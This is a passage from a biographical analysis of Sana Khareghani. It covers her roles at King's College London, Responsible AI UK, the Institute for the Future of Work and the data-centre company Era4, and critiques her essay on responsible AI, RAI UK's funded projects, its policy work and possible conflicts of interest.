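King's College London made Khareghani a professor of practice, a post universities give for professional experience rather than an academic research career, in 2023, according to both directories. The earliest dated record is from 3 October that year, when CompTIA listed her as a conference speaker and gave her current posts as the professorship and AI policy lead for Responsible AI UK (RAI UK). She had mentioned neither post in an interview that March, so she probably took up both between spring and autumn. Champions Speakers dates the RAI UK role to 2022, but the programme did not launch until 2023.

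Khareghani became a trustee of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a charity that studies how technology changes jobs, on 14 December 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees Institute for the Future of Work*. Gina Neff, who chairs RAI UK's strategy group, became a trustee on the same day. IFOW announced both appointments two months later, which probably explains why Champions Speakers dates Khareghani's to 2024.

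Khareghani is also on the board of Technovation, a non-profit that brings girls from under-represented communities into technology. Champions Speakers gives the only date for her joining, 2019. If that is right, she was running the Office for AI at the time. Responsible AI UK also lists her as an adviser to Tortoise Media's AI Index, which ranks countries by their strength in AI.

### Her March 2023 interview

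Soon after leaving government, Khareghani told Global Government Forum that she wanted to hear how other countries were handling infrastructure ("from data to compute"), AI adoption and AI governance. These topics closely match the three parts of the National AI Strategy, so her priorities had changed little since she left.

Estonia inspired her more than any other country, for its digital public services. She thought its government understood that AI technologies are "not magic dust" but one ingredient in a solution. She also admired the network run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which she said made it easier than elsewhere for professors to move into new fields and own part of a company while remaining respected academics. Canada's visa for experts impressed her too, because it came through within a week and let the expert's partner work.

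By 2026 Khareghani herself held both a professorship and a company post. Hers is a professorship of practice, so her example doesn't show that British research academics can combine such roles.

### "AI for Everybody"

In *Reimagining AI Futures*, an essay for King's subtitled "AI for Everybody", Khareghani wants developers to ask "Does the world need this?" before they design a model. She takes the idea from the film *Jurassic Park*, whose scientists work out how to recreate dinosaurs without considering whether they should. The essay is undated, but she probably wrote it in 2023 or soon after, since she treats ChatGPT's rapid improvement as recent.

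The question is sensible, but she doesn't explain how to answer it, who should decide what the world needs, or what should happen when the answer is no. A company that expects to profit from a model has a reason to answer yes.

Khareghani's main example is again a hiring tool that learns from past records to rate women lower. She argues that the developer must actively correct this. Removing applicants' sex from the data would often not be enough, because the model could find the same pattern in other details, such as a career break or membership of a women's sports team. The developer would also need to check whether similar men and women received different scores and, if so, change the data or the model.

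This places the duty on the developer, unlike the framework her team outlined. In the essay she expects government to shape regulation, but she also relies on companies to keep thinking about ethics, because technologists are moving faster than regulators. That speed could equally be a reason not to rely on companies, since a firm that delays a product to remove bias may lose customers to one that doesn't.

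Khareghani also argues that the benefits of AI depend on how many people use it, and that people will hold back unless they understand it, believe it is safe and can see that it helps with their own problems. In her view, government, industry and AI experts have explained the technology badly and haven't involved civil society enough in creating it. She makes a similar argument about companies in her 2024 article on regulation.

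The argument is plausible for services that people can refuse, such as a health chatbot. It is weaker for AI at work or in public services, where people may have to use a system or accept its decisions without trusting it. High adoption would therefore not prove that the public trusted AI.

She also fears that AI will widen the divide between rich countries and the Global South, the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many governments there must deal with poverty, health and security before AI. Their people have less access to the digital platforms that generate training data, and few help design models. She worries that AI will then solve "the problems of the few", or that its makers will build products first and look for problems afterwards. Khareghani wants international projects that include these countries, and thinks the UK should take an active role.

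More representative data would solve only part of this problem. An app for diagnosing crop diseases should work better in Kenya if it is trained on photographs from Kenyan farms, but a foreign company could still own it, set the price and decide when to withdraw it. Including more people in the data also would not give their governments a say in the rules. In July 2025 Responsible AI UK published a white paper on governance with partners in India, Indonesia, Africa and South America. According to RAI UK's annual report (2025), the paper criticises the direct transfer of AI governance from rich countries to poorer ones.

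Khareghani argues that developers should match the scale of a model to the problem, because large models and the data needed to train them add to carbon emissions. For example, a company that wants to send each incoming email to the right department could use a small model built for that task instead of a chatbot that can also write software. Training a separate small model for each task also takes energy, whereas thousands of customers can share one large model. But for a narrow task repeated millions of times, the small model would usually use less energy.

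### What Responsible AI UK funds

Responsible AI UK funds research on many of the problems in her essay. The University of Southampton leads the programme, and Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI there, is its chief executive. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) provides the money.

The largest grants, about £3.5 million each, went to three "keystone" projects, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads one on AI in policing and the courts. A tool may use data from one part of the justice system and affect someone's life in another, and Oswald considers a miscarriage of justice "only a matter of time". At Queen Mary University of London, Maria Liakata's team studies the limits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in medicine and law. Simone Stumpf's project at the University of Glasgow is developing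 tools that would let people without a background in AI check a system for bias and invented facts.

UKRI also gave £750,000 to a project on including the public's views in AI research and policy, and £650,000 to one on how responsible AI could raise productivity. In January 2026 RAI UK (2026) announced 11 smaller collaboration grants worth almost £200,000 in total, or about £18,000 each. One funds an evaluation of software that turns speech into clinical notes in NHS hospitals, and another funds research on how AI affects the gender pay gap. According to RAI UK's *research overview*, the programme also supports research led by its own postdoctoral staff and projects that put existing findings to use.

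RAI UK's budget appears as both £31 million and £35 million because UKRI added money after the launch. The UK government's *54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* gave the Southampton consortium's share as £31 million. UKRI later committed "an additional £4 million". It did not publish a total, but the two amounts add up to the £35 million that RAI UK now uses. Khareghani's biographies gave £31 million in October 2023 and £35 million by June 2026. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* still gives £31 million, and it lists the programme's length as five years, whereas UKRI lists four. By January 2026 RAI UK had put more than £17 million into projects, about half of the larger budget.

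### Her policy work for the programme

Khareghani has chaired the part of RAI UK responsible for public engagement, outreach and policy. RAI UK reported that about three-quarters of its policy activity in 2024/25 concerned UK national policymaking. It responded to government consultations on copyright and on a tool to help organisations manage AI. Besides the paper on poorer countries, it published white papers on ways to check that AI is trustworthy and on lessons from British and European research.

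It is hard to tell how much of this was her work. RAI UK credits its consultation responses to named authors, and she is not among them, although a policy lead can set priorities and arrange meetings without writing the documents. The programme also counted 36 influences on policy by August 2025, but that figure covers all its researchers and doesn't show which policies changed as a result.

RAI UK, where Khareghani leads on policy, sent one of the responses to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and Sarah Kiden, who co-wrote it, gave oral evidence on 29 October 2025. The committee later rejected much of the approach Khareghani's Office had outlined. In its summary, RAI UK said the submission covered possible changes to the law but did not specify which ones it wanted.

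Her own role is clearest in the International Ambassadors Council, which RAI UK launched in October 2025 to build a worldwide network on responsible AI. She is its deputy chair, according to Responsible AI UK, and she and Wendy Hall, who co-led the 2017 review behind the AI Sector Deal, ran its first meeting. Participants came from China, Australia, the United States and India. They wanted to connect research institutions with AI safety institutes, test systems jointly, and make different countries' frameworks compatible without making them identical.

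They also agreed to look for "apolitical niches" where the Council could have a visible effect. This aim is modest but probably realistic for a group with both Chinese and American participants. The members planned to meet in Delhi in February 2026 to continue work on a roadmap and set up a group to write white papers. At the end of 2025, the Council had not yet produced anything that would show whether governments or companies would listen to it.

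### Era4

London Tech Week listed Khareghani as Chief Strategy Officer of Era4 in June 2026. Her starting date is unconfirmed. The company launched in 2025 as Carbon3.ai and changed its name in 2026, according to BeBeez's *era4 plans landfill gas powered data center in canterbury uk* (2026), so she joined between 2025 and June 2026 unless she was involved before the launch.

She appears to have kept her other posts. London Tech Week listed the King's professorship and the RAI UK role alongside the Era4 job. IFOW's page *The team*, which includes trustees appointed in April 2026, still lists the first two. It is unconfirmed whether she has held all three since June.

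Era4 turns former industrial sites into data centres for AI, it says in London Tech Week's *Era4*. It generates its own electricity from solar panels and landfill gas, the methane that rotting waste gives off. At Canterbury, for instance, it wants to build a data centre of about 1,200 square metres on unused land at a landfill. A generating station there would burn the gas and send electricity to the computers by private cable, reducing the need for power from the national grid. A petition against the project had 119 signatures when BeBeez reported on it.

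Most of the business is still a plan. Computer Weekly reported that the company, then called Carbon3.ai, intended to build a national network of more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. In June 2026 Civo, a British cloud company that works with Era4, said Era4 had about 50 megawatts of generating capacity and a "clear pathway" to over 500. The Russian site ServerNews reported in *Era4 раскрыла подробности о гигаваттном ЦОД гиперскейл-уровня на месте бывшего металлургического завода* (2026) that Era4's proposed campus at a former steelworks in Newport could have up to 400,000 AI chips and a one-gigawatt power supply. That is about 20 times the generating capacity Civo reported in June. Era4 expects to open the first phase in 2027.

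Civo and Era4 advertise their joint service as "fully sovereign", meaning under British control. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrats' technology spokesperson in the House of Lords, welcomed it and warned that without British infrastructure, sovereign AI could remain "a slogan without substance". But the equipment is largely American. Gayton (2026) reported in *Era4 ties financial sovereignty to Britain’s AI infrastructure* that Era4's working site at Chesterfield uses Nvidia systems supplied by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and that the company also depends on licensed software.

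Karl Havard, Era4's chief commercial officer, answered this by comparing the equipment to his American motorcycle, which he owns and controls. The comparison works for machines Era4 has already bought, but not for software it can use only under a licence or for the next generation of chips, which it would still have to buy from abroad. Reynolds's worry about losing access to American technology would therefore apply to Era4 too.

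Khareghani's post may also conflict with her essay. She wanted developers to use no more computing than a problem requires, but a company that sells computing capacity earns more when its customers use more. Era4's answer is cleaner power. Burning landfill gas helps if the methane would otherwise escape, because methane warms the climate far more than the carbon dioxide it turns into. The benefit is smaller if the landfill already sells electricity to the grid, since another power station would have to replace what the data centre took. Even with cleaner power, a particular model may be larger than it needs to be.

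Khareghani's roles at Era4 and RAI UK could conflict if she advised on computing infrastructure for RAI UK, which is publicly funded and advises the government on AI policy. Era4 stands to gain if the government supports British computing capacity, and Civo promoted its partnership with Era4 as a platform for companies backed by the government's £500 million AI fund. Her London Tech Week biography discloses both roles, and there is no evidence that either has influenced her work in the other.

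### Recent statements and catastrophic risk

In her 2025 statement on the Ambassadors Council, Khareghani repeated the main idea of her essay, that responsible AI is "all encompassing, end-to-end", and added that it needs everyone's participation. London Tech Week listed her for two sessions on 10 June 2026, one on companies' data strategies and the other on turning the UK's AI ambitions into growth. The listing gives the sessions' titles but not her remarks. Both titles are about using AI rather than restraining it, but this is weak evidence of a change in her views, since conference organisers often choose the topics.

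Khareghani does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control over AI in the King's essay, the 2023 interview or the Council statement. All three are short and about other subjects, so they do not show whether she considers these risks serious. Her institutions' work does not show this either. The commitments on catastrophic risk in the National AI Strategy were ministers' policy, and Ramchurn, not Khareghani, was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of advanced AI by 100 experts.
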